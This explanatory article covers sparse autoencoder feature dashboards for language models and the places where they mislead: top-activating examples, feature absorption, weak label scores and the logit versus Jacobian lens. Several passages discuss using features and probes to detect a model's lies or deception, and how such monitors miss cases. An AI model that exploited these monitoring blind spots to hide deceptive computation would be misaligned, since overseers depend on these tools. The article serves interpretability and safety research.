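# What feature dashboards fail to show about a language model's internal computation

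## What is a feature dashboard, and at which points can it lose something?

A feature dashboard is a web page that summarises one feature, a small part of what a language model computes. A feature is a direction in the model's internal numbers that a second, much smaller network has identified. It often corresponds to something a person can name, such as Arabic script, neuroscience or the Golden Gate Bridge. The page shows the passages of text on which the feature is strongest, the words it makes the model more likely to produce, a few statistics, and a short label, usually written by another language model. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, established the format in 2023. Neuronpedia, an open-source site by the engineer Johnny Lin, now hosts many of these pages. Visitors can search more than 50 million features and other directions from models by Google DeepMind, OpenAI,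 Alibaba, Meta and others.

Feature dashboards appeal to safety researchers because they offer a way to examine a model without relying on what it writes. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. Researchers at OpenAI found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) that this ability grows with better pretraining. When a model writes down less of its reasoning, researchers depend more on tools that read its internals and on knowing what those tools leave out.

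### From text to features

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and its basic task is to predict the next one. The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes it through a stack of layers. Some parts of a layer bring in information from earlier tokens, and others process the information already at the current token. Each layer adds its result to a running sum called the residual stream, which later layers read. An activation is the list of numbers at one layer for one token position. A 100-token passage in a 40-layer model produces 4,000 residual-stream activations, each thousands of numbers long, and none of those numbers is labelled with a meaning.

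A neuron, a single unit inside a layer, is a poor unit of meaning because it can respond to several unrelated kinds of text. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The leading explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a model has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it represents each concept with its own combination of neurons, which is a direction in the space of activations. These directions can overlap a little without much confusion because only a few concepts are present at any one token.

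If concepts are directions, the practical problem is to recover the directions. The usual instrument is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network with one hidden layer that learns to rebuild activations from a few active entries of a large dictionary. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues used in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, an encoder first turns an activation $\mathbf{x}$ into a strength for each of $F$ features:

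$$f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{e}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + c_i)$$

Here $\mathbf{e}_i$ is a pattern that the encoder compares with the activation, and $c_i$ is an offset that sets how good the match must be. ReLU replaces negative results with zero, so a feature that does not match is simply off. A decoder then builds a copy of the activation, $\mathbf{x}'$, by adding up the directions $\mathbf{d}_i$ of the active features, each in proportion to its strength, on top of a fixed bias $\mathbf{b}$:

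$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{b} + f_1\mathbf{d}_1 + f_2\mathbf{d}_2 + \dots + f_F\mathbf{d}_F$$

Training adjusts all these weights to make the following quantity small on average over many activations (the bars stand for the length of a vector):

$$|\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{x}'|^2 + \lambda\,\big(f_1|\mathbf{d}_1| + f_2|\mathbf{d}_2| + \dots + f_F|\mathbf{d}_F|\big)$$

The first term rewards an accurate copy of the activation. The second penalizes every active feature, so the SAE does best when it explains each activation with few of them, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty includes the length of the decoder direction, $|\mathbf{d}_i|$, because the SAE could otherwise make the penalty almost zero by shrinking all the strengths and stretching all the directions to compensate.

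Neither term in the SAE's training loss rewards a feature for being understandable to people or for affecting what the model does afterwards. The SAE is trained only on activations, so learning a concept that is rare or shifts the activation only slightly does little to reduce its loss, however much a safety researcher might care about that concept.

Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. On an average token, fewer than 300 features were active, and the reconstructed activations accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the originals. The rest was reconstruction error, which no dashboard describes. Later SAEs differ in some details, such as Gemma Scope from Google DeepMind, which replaces the ReLU with a variant that has a threshold. But each feature still has an encoder that determines when it is active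 and a decoder direction that determines what it contributes, and a dashboard reports on both.

### What the panels hold

Bricken and colleagues built a page for every feature in their dictionaries. Feature 3450, one of 4,096 in a dictionary for a one-layer model, responds to Arabic script. It is a good first example because anyone can check whether a text contains that script.

The most prominent panel shows the top-activating examples. Software runs the model over a reference corpus, records the feature's strength at every token, and prints the passages around the highest peaks, with each token coloured by strength. Templeton and colleagues drew their illustrations from the top 20 passages for each feature. For feature 3450, the top passages are in Arabic script. Tokenizers often split an Arabic character into two tokens, and the colouring shows that the feature typically fires only on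 the second, a detail that a short label would probably omit.

The dashboard also shows samples from lower ranges of activation, which matter because features become less specific as they activate more weakly. The Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet nearly always responds to the bridge when it is strongly active, but at weaker activations it also responds to other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and various monuments. Templeton and colleagues offer several possible reasons without choosing between them, including that the model uses activation strength to express confidence, that the feature also covers related ideas but activates more weakly for them, and that the SAE has separated its features imperfectly.

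A histogram shows how many tokens activate the feature at each strength, leaving out tokens on which the feature is inactive. For the Arabic feature, Bricken and colleagues also coloured the bars by an independent score of how likely each piece of text was to be in Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. That share is 25% where the feature is barely active and 98% where its strength exceeds 5. Few dashboards include such a score, because few concepts have their own block of Unicode characters. Most show only the plain histogram and a density figure, the percentage of tokens on which the feature is active.

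The list of promoted tokens has a different origin. At its last step a language model multiplies the residual stream by a large matrix, the unembedding $\mathbf{W}_U$, which yields a score for every token in the vocabulary. A dashboard applies that matrix directly to the feature's direction. The research group EleutherAI computes the scores as the product of $\mathbf{W}_U$ and the decoder direction, with no corpus involved:

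$$\text{token scores for feature } i = \mathbf{W}_U\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

In a one-layer model, this is close to the feature's real effect because no later layers intervene. Bricken and colleagues' features sit inside the layer, so their formula also includes a matrix that maps the direction to the residual stream and a correction for rescaling. In a deep model, the calculation skips every layer between the feature and the output, a shortcut known as the logit lens. For feature 3450, most of the vocabulary has values near zero, and a small group with much higher values contains Arabic characters and the token fragments that make them up.

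A current page looks much the same. Neuronpedia has one for feature 20156 in a dictionary of 131,072 features, trained on layer 9 of Google's Gemma-2-9B-IT. The feature is for the word "dashboard". Its top promoted token is "Dashboard", with a score of 2.17, followed by variants in other cases, the plural, and "Dash". The lowest-scoring tokens include "wine", "Jews" and "EconPapers", but none scores below −0.36, which looks like noise. The feature's density is 0.003%. The reference corpus for the page was 24,576 snippets of 128 tokens, or a little over 3 million tokens. If the density comes from that corpus, everything the page can show about when the feature fires is based on roughly a hundred tokens.

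The choice of corpus therefore matters a good deal. A newer Neuronpedia page, for a 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, draws on 238,145 chat excerpts of 512 tokens, about forty times as much text. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) ran 10 million tokens of web text through a Gemma SAE in pieces of 256 tokens, and 15% of its features never fired. With text closer to the SAE's training data, 1% never fired.

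A dashboard also includes an automatic label, a description proposed by a language model because no team can read millions of pages. In Paulo and colleagues' pipeline, software picks 40 passages of 32 tokens on which the feature is active, marks the active tokens and their strengths, and prompts Llama 3.1 70B, a model from Meta, to describe what the passages have in common. A scoring model then uses only the label to distinguish activating passages from others; if it cannot, the label is poor. Labelling a million features this way costs about $200. Because the passages are only 32 tokens long, Paulo and colleagues expect their method to do badly on features that track something over a longer stretch, which they leave to future work. They also found features with no simple description in terms of the input. For example, one in a late layer of Gemma 2 makes the model produce words about reputation,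 and this effect is much easier to describe than the texts that activate the feature.

One of Neuronpedia's own recipes gives the labelling model 24 tokens around each peak, the peak token itself and the ten most promoted tokens. The recent labels range from useful ones ("browser developer tools", "legal representation") to "through", "study what" and the single letter "M". In one case the labelling model never reached an answer, and the site stored several hundred words of its reasoning as the label. Lin and Chanin (2026) acknowledge in *Natural Language Autoencoders* that much of this is judgement, and that the result varies with the wording of the prompt, the data the labelling model sees and how long it may think. Two models labelled the "dashboard" feature, for example. One wrote "dashboard", and the other described references to a dashboard interface or related components in code. A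 reader who saw only the second label might think the feature is about programming.

The panels can also conflict. On Neuronpedia's page for feature 195 in a dictionary for GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, the label is "JavaScript code snippets for creating image galleries", yet the top promoted tokens are "2017" and "UK", and the list also includes "Corbyn". The label may be wrong, but the two panels don't have to match, because they describe different halves of the SAE. The texts behind the label depend on the encoder, which determines when the feature is on, while the promoted tokens come only from the decoder direction.

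### Steering, ablation and probes

Beyond observation, two kinds of intervention test whether a feature does what its page suggests. Ablation means removing a feature, usually by setting its strength to zero, and running the rest of the model to see what changes. When Bricken and colleagues ablated feature 3450 throughout a short Arabic passage, the model got worse at predicting the Arabic tokens and slightly better at predicting the full stop, which other scripts also use. Their pages show such effects by underlining the affected tokens. Steering means adding or subtracting a direction in the activations to see how the model's behaviour changes. Bricken and colleagues gave their model the numbers from 1 to 10, held the Arabic feature at its highest observed strength, and sampled continuations to check that the effect fitted the label. Neuronpedia lets visitors steer larger models in a browser.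 The site's guide, *SAE Features*, explains that they can also enter their own text to see where a feature fires, which is often the quickest way to catch a bad label.

A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on activations to detect a property chosen in advance, using examples with and without that property. Because it doesn't need a dictionary, it is a useful check on dashboards. But unlike a dictionary, it can't reveal features that nobody thought to look for.

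### Four points of loss

Between a computation inside the model and a person reading about it, there are four places where something can drop out.

The computation may not be in the activation being inspected. An SAE of this kind reads one layer, at one token position at a time. That activation may contain results from earlier layers and earlier tokens, but it cannot contain anything the model computes in a later layer or at a later token. For example, if a model carries the one in a long addition at layer 25 and the only dashboards are for layer 9, they will not show that step.

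Information may be present in the activation but have no entry in the dictionary. The SAE had a limited number of entries and a training loss weighted towards common, large effects, so the information ends up in the reconstruction error or scattered across features for other things. Suppose the activation encodes that a customer is bluffing, but the dictionary has entries only for customers and for poker.

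A dashboard may mislead even when the dictionary contains the right feature. Suppose a feature responds to any reluctant agreement, but the twenty passages that activate it most strongly all happen to be divorce settlements. A careful reader will take it for a legal feature, and nothing on the dashboard will show that this is wrong.

A page may also be accurate but have a label that doesn't help searchers find it. If the passages on a page show people hiding their motives but the label is "dialogue in novels", a search for "deception" won't return it. Neuronpedia offers two kinds of search. One compares the query with the labels, so faults in the labels affect its results. The other runs a text through the model and lists the features that activate most strongly. This avoids the problem of bad labels, but the searcher needs a suitable text and has to read through the results.

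Distinguishing the four kinds of loss matters because their repairs have little in common. A better labelling model can't help when the dictionary lacks the concept, and even a dictionary ten times the size would miss a computation that takes place after the layer it covers. Someone searching the dashboard can't tell which loss has occurred from an empty result. If a search for deception returns nothing, any of the four could be the reason, or the model may not represent deception at all.

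Probes help to tell the cases apart. If a probe can separate a model's lies from its honest answers at layer 20, the activation contains something that distinguishes them, and the loss must come later. If no feature in the layer-20 dictionary separates the same answers, the dictionary is the likely source of the loss. If a feature does separate them but its top passages seem to be about something else, the display is at fault. If the passages look right and the search still missed the feature, the label is at fault. However, the lies in the training examples might be longer than the honest answers, in which case the probe may have learned to measure length. A probe that fails proves little, because the model may hold the information in a form that a simple classifier can't detect. Even a sound probe establishes only that the information is available at that layer, and ablation and steering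 are needed to test whether the model uses it.

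## Do the top-activating texts show what a feature responds to?

The top-activating examples on a dashboard cover a small and unusual part of what a common feature responds to. If a feature is active on 0.1% of the tokens in a 100-million-token corpus, it fires 100,000 times. If the dashboard shows the 20 passages with the highest peaks, those peaks make up 0.02% of the firings. The passages may contain other firings, but even if each were 128 tokens long and the feature fired on every token, they would contain 2,560 firings, under 3% of the total.

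The top passages cover a larger share of a rare feature's firings. The "dashboard" feature in Gemma fired on roughly a hundred tokens of its reference corpus, so 20 passages cover about a fifth of them. But the software picks the passages by strength, so all 20 can fit a label that is wrong for most firings. If a feature fires 100,000 times and its label fits only the strongest 1%, the label still fits 1,000 firings, including the top 20. Twenty firings picked at random would test the label better. If half of the feature's firings had nothing to do with the label, all 20 would fit it less than once in a million tries.

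### What else makes the feature fire

How much this matters depends on what the weaker firings mean. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a 2024 forum post by an interpretability researcher, objects to naming features after their strongest examples. Judging by eye from Anthropic's graph, the researcher estimated that under 10% of the Golden Gate Bridge feature's activations are really about the bridge. Another feature that Templeton and colleagues highlighted in Claude 3 Sonnet responds to errors in computer code, but it also fires on many things that are not code errors. An overseer who shuts a model down whenever this feature fires will get too many false alarms, and a higher threshold will let some real errors through.

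A commenter replied that strength should count. Removing weak activations harms a model's predictions less than removing strong ones, so it makes sense to weight each firing by its strength. If a tenth of the firings have strength 9 and fit the label, and the rest have strength 1 and don't, the label covers 10% of the feature's activity by count and 50% by total strength. The commenter also pointed to one of Anthropic's own interventions. When the code error feature was ablated, the model responded to faulty code by predicting the output of working code. That is good evidence that the model uses the feature to represent errors. It is weaker evidence that the alarm would work, because the alarm has to work at whatever strength the feature has when something goes wrong. The commenter also suggested that a model might represent deception through weak activations of several features whose labels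 all come from their strong ones, which would be worse for dashboards.

The worry that top-activating texts can mislead is older than SAEs. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied neurons in the last layer of BERT, an early language model from Google. They ranked 624,712 sentences from four corpora by how strongly each activated a given neuron. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the question site Quora asked about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from one set of Wikipedia passages opened with a date, and the top sentences from novels described people taking out an object, such as a business card or a walkie-talkie. Anyone who had seen only one corpus would have formed a clear but wrong idea of what the neuron responds to.

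Bolukbasi and colleagues had two annotators read sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set was top-activating or randomly drawn. Both annotators saw a pattern in 80% of the neurons' top-activating sets and 14% of the random ones, and each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four corpora. The annotators also saw patterns in 82% of the top-activating sets for randomly chosen directions. The researchers attributed this partly to the geometry of BERT's activation space. Sentences from one corpus occupy their own region, where nearby sentences tend to be similar, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction will resemble each other.

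An SAE feature is more likely than a BERT neuron to have a single meaning, because training pushes it to be off most of the time. But a dashboard usually draws on one corpus, so the same mistake is still possible. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, found several cases while trying to reproduce Anthropic's results with public dictionaries for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They did reproduce the basic results. A layer-18 feature labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" fired on coffee vocabulary in English, German and Japanese, and amplifying it changed the model's stated favourite drink from a margarita to coffee.

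A layer-29 feature labeled "references to coffee" fires on the fragment "coff", and so on "coffin" as well. With the feature suppressed, the model completed a sentence about a funeral with words like "casket" instead of "coffin". Most words in ordinary text that begin with "coff" are presumably about coffee, which would explain the label. A feature supposedly for Morocco fires on "morsel" and "morals", and one for exposure to hazards or influential experiences also fires on photographic exposure. Another, whose label mentions climate change, is active on 96.67% of all tokens. Ronge and colleagues chose their examples by hand, so the study gives no failure rate. They argue that, for safety-critical uses, a few failures this easy to find are already a reason for concern.

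### What fails to make it fire

A list of texts that activate a feature also can't show the texts on which it should have fired but didn't. If every top passage for a feature is a harmful request, the feature may respond to all harmful requests or only to an arbitrary subset, and the dashboard would look the same in both cases.

Tian, Tian and Hu devised a test for this in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025). For each feature, they collected 15 activating passages, ten from the top of the activation range and five from across it, with a bias towards strong activations. They then had GPT-4.1 mini, an OpenAI model, write ten new texts of the same kind, and defined the feature's sensitivity as the share that activated it. The prompt did not include a label for the feature, so a poor label could not distort the result.

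Tian and colleagues applied the test to a dictionary of about a million features for Gemma 2 2B. Most features did well, but of the 1,347 whose labels scored at least 0.9 on a standard test, 82 (6%) fired on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 fired on a fifth or fewer. The new texts might have been bad imitations, so the researchers had people compare texts with a feature's real examples without knowing where each text came from. The judges rated 79% of the texts that had not activated the feature as indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83% of the texts that had.

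The 6% figure may be too low for the dictionary as a whole. To be tested, a feature needs at least 15 examples from 2 million tokens and has to stay active when the passages are cut to about 20 tokens. Only 2,061 of the 10,000 sampled features met both conditions, and Tian and colleagues acknowledge that the requirements may favour simpler features. They also found that adding features to a dictionary, the usual way to capture more concepts, lowers average sensitivity.

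Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, identified one cause. In a dictionary for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, feature 6510 looks like a detector for words that start with S. It fires on most of them but is silent on "short". Another feature, 1085, fires on "short" and contributes the "starts with S" information in its place. They call this feature absorption, and it follows from the penalty in the SAE's training loss. Let $\mathbf{p}$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $\mathbf{s}$ the direction for "short", each of length 1 and at right angles to the other. On the word "short" the activation contains $\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{s}$. The SAE can rebuild it with two features or with one merged feature, and the copy is equally accurate, but the penalties differ:

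$$\text{two features: } \lambda(|\mathbf{p}| + |\mathbf{s}|) = 2\lambda \qquad \text{one merged feature: } \lambda|\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{s}| = \sqrt{2}\,\lambda \approx 1.41\lambda$$

The merged feature incurs a smaller sparsity penalty, so training favours a "short" feature that includes the S direction and an S feature that switches off for "short". Penalising the number of active features has the same effect, because one feature is active instead of two. Merging lowers the penalty whenever one concept always comes with another, as "short" always comes with an initial S.

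Chanin and colleagues produced the effect in a small artificial example. The SAE perfectly recovered four independent features. But when the second feature occurred only alongside the first, the SAE's version of the first stopped firing whenever the second was present. They also checked that the absorbed information affects the model's output in Gemma. Ablating feature 1085 strongly affected the model's ability to name the first letter of "short", but not after they removed the S component from the feature's direction.

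Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model dictionary they tested, hundreds in all, and more of it in wider and sparser ones. A linear probe identified first letters better than any dictionary's best single feature. These results all concern spelling, where the right answer is always clear. The researchers suggest that such gaps would matter for detecting deceptive behaviour, but did not measure it. If a dictionary had a general feature for lying and a specific one for insurance fraud, the same incentive would apply, and a monitor that tracked only the general feature could miss the fraud.

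### What a label's score measures

A scoring model checks each label on passages that the labelling model has not seen. In detection, it predicts whether each passage activates the feature. In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and it predicts whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the feature. In simulation, an older method, it predicts the feature's strength at every token, and these predictions are correlated with the real strengths. Simulation costs at least five times as much as detection or fuzzing.

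Paulo and colleagues scored each label on 100 activating and 100 non-activating passages. For their larger Gemma dictionary, the median score was 0.76 for fuzzing and 0.74 for detection, compared with 0.51 for randomly assigned labels. Labels written by a person scored about the same as the model's, at 0.75 and 0.74. Fuzzing scores also had a rank correlation of 0.69 with human ratings of the labels.

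But a label can score well even when it is far too broad. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) gives the example of a feature that fires at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop". A label that mentions only the word "stop" scores well, because it covers every real activation and the test contains few other uses of the word. Tests usually take their non-activating passages from the corpus at random, so few of them closely resemble the text that activates the feature.

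Features are rarely active, which makes this worse. Suppose a label lets the scoring model recognise 90% of activating passages and wrongly accept 1% of the others. Its accuracy on an evenly balanced test is an excellent 94.5%. But if the feature is active in one passage in a thousand, then among 100,000 passages the model selects 90 of the 100 that activate the feature and 999 that don't, so about 92% of its selections are wrong. A test with 100 non-activating passages would contain about one of these errors.

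Another way to test a label is to write new text from it and check whether the feature fires. EleutherAI tried this on 300 labels for GPT-2 features and found that a significant fraction produced no activating sentences. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature that Neuronpedia labels as web development instructions. Texts written from that label never activate the feature, because it responds to the programming language Dart. Another feature is labelled as third-person singular verbs but responds to the word "Hates" in film titles. Both are illustrations from a paper that proposes a better labelling model, so they are weak evidence of how common such labels are.

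Even an accurate label may fit many features equally well. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) examined a public set of 722 features that experts had labelled by hand, taken from Gemma 2 2B and the small research model Pythia 70M. McCann found only 235 different labels, and 82.1% of the features shared theirs with at least one other. The label "plural nouns" applied to 101 features. Identifying one of 722 features takes $\log_2 722 \approx 9.5$ bits of information, and the average label supplies 6.65. The missing 2.85 bits amount to choosing among about seven features.

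A detection score can't reveal this because it tests how well a label fits one feature's activations, without checking whether it fits another's equally well. The 82.1% is probably not typical of whole dictionaries, because the most common labels in this set are nearly all about nouns, verbs and pronouns, which means it has unusually many similar features. Some of the repetition may also be harmless, since a model can carry the same information through several layers. McCann expects automatic labels to repeat at least as often but has not tested this. Ronge and colleagues did find three features in different layers of Llama that were all labeled "references to coffee" but responded to different words and had different effects when steered.

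A high score may not even show that the model has learned anything. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose trained weights they had replaced with random numbers. These copies can't do anything useful with language. The researchers then used Llama 3.1 70B to label and score 100 features from each SAE. For the smallest models, the random copies scored lower than the trained versions, but for the largest, the fuzzing scores of the two overlapped.

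As a control, Heap and colleagues gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, and scores fell to near chance. This suggests that random networks scored well because they still respond to the same word in a consistent way. An SAE can therefore find a feature for "station", and the label "the word station" predicts its activations very well. In support of this explanation, the researchers found that feature activations in trained models were spread more widely over different tokens in later layers, as one would expect of more abstract features, while features in the random copies stayed tied to one or a few tokens.

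The scores can distinguish a trained dictionary from an untrained one. When Paulo and colleagues labelled the features of an untrained SAE on a trained model, the median fuzzing score was only 0.55. But the scores may not distinguish a dictionary of learned concepts from a dictionary of words in the input, which matters more to a reader who wants to know whether a model represents something like deception.

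*DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface for diagnosing features whose labels fail, and examines how well scores separate good labels from bad when people check the results. For each of 16,384 features in Gemma 2 9B, the interface shows 20 passages from four bands of activation strength, along with labels from three language models and three scores for each label. Users distinguish labels that miss a pattern from features that have no coherent pattern. They also compare similar features side by side. One comparison showed that a feature for words beginning with "sta" did not respond to "state", which has its own feature. Both features had faithful labels, and neither feature's page would have shown a problem on its own.

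Three interpretability researchers each spent about two hours with the system. They judged 88, 85 and 106 features by hand, and a classifier extended their judgements to the rest. By this method, 45% to 51% of features had good labels, while 43% to 46% fired on passages with no common pattern. These totals are rough because the classifier's judgements poorly matched a reference set of 233 features, which one of the system's developers made with help from Claude Opus 4.8. The classifier's F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) was only 0.23 to 0.29, while the researchers' own judgements matched the set fairly well, at 0.60 to 0.65.

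An automatic scoring rule with default thresholds flagged 10% of the incoherent features in the reference set and passed 58% of them as well explained. Experts recognised 67% to 87% of them across sessions. If Kim and colleagues are right that incoherent features are the most common failure, better labels will not fix most of the problem. They acknowledge that some of these features might make sense if described by their effect on the model's output.

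### Wider samples and harder tests

The usual defence against misleading top examples is to show the labelling model passages from the whole range of activation strengths. Paulo and colleagues measured the benefit on more than 500 features, with test passages drawn evenly from ten bands of strength:

| Passages shown to the labelling model | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top examples only | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
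| Evenly from all strengths | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Label assigned at random | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

The embedding score measures whether a label is closer in meaning to activating passages than to others, and labels written from the top examples scored slightly higher on it. On the other two measures, labels written from the whole activation range scored only two to four points higher. Labels from the top examples are narrower and better at excluding non-activating passages, but they miss many weak activations. Labels from the whole range cover more of the weak activations but can become too vague to be useful, like "verbs, prepositions, and adverbs that connect clauses or indicate direction".

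The choice of test passages matters too, because a label written from top-activating passages will score too well if it is also tested on them. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) rescored its labels on random text only, instead of the usual mix of top and random passages. The scores fell significantly, although SAE features still beat the alternatives. Practice has improved since then but remains uneven. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) tests labels on activating passages from ten bands of strength, but its non-activating passages are still random. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), the labelling model sees only top-activating contexts, and each label is then tested on ten examples where the feature is active and ten where it is inactive.

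Near-miss negatives are passages that almost fit the label but do not activate the feature. They can reveal that a label is too broad when random passages do not. For the "don't stop" feature, near misses would be passages with "stop" in other phrases. The label "stop" might be nearly perfect against random passages, but it would wrongly accept every near miss, and its accuracy would drop to 50%. EleutherAI looked for near misses among passages that activate features with similar decoder directions, but left the results in an appendix because the method did not properly account for features that activate together. McCann proposes a related test, in which the scoring model must distinguish passages that activate one feature from passages that activate a similar one. McCann has not yet run this test, which would cost about 32 times as much as an ordinary detection score. The benefit of near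 misses is therefore much harder to quantify than the few points gained from wider sampling.

In principle, near misses could also reveal absorption. A passage containing "short" activates a related feature instead of the S feature, so the label "words that start with S" would be wrong for that passage. A labelling model could then change the label to "words that start with S, except short". The new label would score better, but the dictionary would still have no single feature that fires on every word starting with S.

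## Do the tokens a feature promotes show what it does?

The promoted tokens on a dashboard show what a feature would do if the model had no layers after it. They come from the logit lens, which multiplies a direction $\mathbf{d}$ directly by the unembedding matrix $\mathbf{W}_U$. The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020 to turn the whole activation at any layer and position into a ranked list of tokens.

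The projection works as well as it does because layers add to the residual stream. A feature's contribution at layer 10 stays in the final sum unless a later layer cancels it. But later layers also use the feature to compute further additions, which the projection doesn't include.

A model with two numbers in its residual stream and two tokens in its vocabulary is enough to show the problem. Let the feature's direction be $\mathbf{d}=(0,1)$, and let the rows of $\mathbf{W}_U$ be $(1,0)$ for token A and $(-1,0)$ for token B. The projection gives

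$$\text{A: } (1,0)\cdot(0,1) = 0 \qquad \text{B: } (-1,0)\cdot(0,1) = 0$$

so the feature seems to promote nothing. Now suppose that a later layer responds to $(0,1)$ by adding $(2,0)$. The residual stream ends up at $(2,1)$, and the scores are $+2$ for A and $-2$ for B. The feature has made A about 55 times as likely as B ($e^4 \approx 55$), entirely through a layer that the projection ignores.

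A real page would be more misleading than the two zeros, because the panel always lists the highest-scoring tokens, even when their scores are low. An incoherent list, such as the one with "2017" and "UK" for the GPT-2 feature labelled as JavaScript, may therefore belong to a feature that acts mainly through later layers. The later layer might also add $(2,0)$ in legal documents and $(-2,0)$ in recipes, and then no fixed list of tokens could describe the feature's effect in both.

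### Labels written from outputs

Even the simple projection holds information that the top-activating texts lack. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) compares three kinds of label written by a labelling model. The usual kind is based on texts that activate the feature. The kind that takes the least compute is based on the 50 highest and 50 lowest tokens from the projection. For the third, the researchers ran the language model on 32 short texts with the feature held at a high strength, and gave the labelling model the tokens whose scores changed most. This method includes the effect of later layers.

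The researchers tested whether each label described what activates the feature and how the feature affects the model's output. In the input test, a language model used the label to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The label passed if the first five activated the feature more strongly on average than the other five. In the output test, the researchers steered the model being studied with the feature while it continued openings such as "I think", then did the same with two random features. A judge model then had to pick which of the three sets of texts matched the label, so guessing would be right a third of the time.

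Labels from activating texts generally did better on the input test, and labels from tokens did better on the output test, often by large margins of up to 15 to 30 percentage points. Combining all three sources usually gave the best results on both, with a gain of 6 to 10 points over the best single method for Gemma 2. For example, one feature fires on sentences about business and competition and promotes words about war. Neither pattern is a good label by itself, but together they describe a feature for trade wars and bidding wars.

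Some features are called "dead" because nobody has found a text that activates them. Researchers can still identify the tokens these features promote, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues used labels based on those tokens to find texts that activated some dead features in Gemma 2. However, their output test is a better guide to steering than to ordinary behaviour, because it holds the feature at a high strength on every token.

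Some features have little describable pattern in the inputs that activate them. One example is the "reputation" feature in Gemma 2, whose label had a detection score of only 0.6. Paulo and colleagues call this an output feature, meaning one that causes an easily described property of the output. They expect such features to be a particular problem in capable models. A labelling model would have to approximate the computation leading up to the feature to predict when it fires, which may be very hard even if the feature's effect on the output is simple.

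Scoring these labels requires steering. Paulo and colleagues ask how much more probable a scoring model finds the label after reading steered text than after reading ordinary text:

$$S = \text{average of } \big[\log p(\text{label} \mid \text{steered text}) - \log p(\text{label} \mid \text{ordinary text})\big]$$

If steering makes the label ten times as probable, $S$ is about 2.3. The comparison is fair only between interventions of equal strength, because a strong enough intervention can make a model repeat a single word, and that output is easy to label.

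### The Jacobian lens

Running the rest of the model for every feature is slow, and the result depends on the prompts. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, an Anthropic study, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) replace all the later layers with one matrix that approximates their average effect. They call this the Jacobian lens, or J-lens.

A Jacobian is a table of sensitivities. Each entry gives the change in one number at the final layer per small change in one number at an earlier layer. Gurnee and colleagues run the model on a piece of ordinary text and work backward from the final layer to compute this table for layer $\ell$. They include the effect of each position $t$ on its own output and on the outputs at all later positions $t'$. Then they average over positions and over a thousand texts of 128 tokens:

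$$\mathbf{J}_\ell = \text{average of } \frac{\partial\, \mathbf{h}_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial\, \mathbf{h}_{\ell,\,t}} \quad \text{over texts, } t \text{ and } t' \ge t$$

To read an activation $\mathbf{h}_\ell$, they multiply it by $\mathbf{J}_\ell$ and then apply the model's usual last steps, which are a rescaling, the unembedding and a conversion of scores to probabilities:

$$\text{lens}(\mathbf{h}_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\mathbf{W}_U\,\mathrm{norm}(\mathbf{J}_\ell\,\mathbf{h}_\ell)\big)$$

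The logit lens is the special case in which $\mathbf{J}_\ell$ changes nothing. For a feature, the corrected token scores are $\mathbf{W}_U\mathbf{J}_\ell\mathbf{d}$. In the two-number model,

$$\mathbf{J} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \mathbf{J}\mathbf{d} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

and the scores come out as $+2$ and $-2$, as they should.

The averaging separates what an activation generally makes the model likely to output from how the model uses it in one text. But it can also cancel out effects that differ between contexts. If a layer adds $(2,0)$ in legal documents and $(-2,0)$ in recipes, and both are equally common, the average is zero and the J-lens misses the effect, just as the logit lens does.

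Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on prompts that require an unstated intermediate step. For one prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to identify the planet Mars and then give its colour. The J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also found "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but below layer 58 (layers are numbered from 0 to 100 by depth) it produced fragments such as "vah" and "valea".

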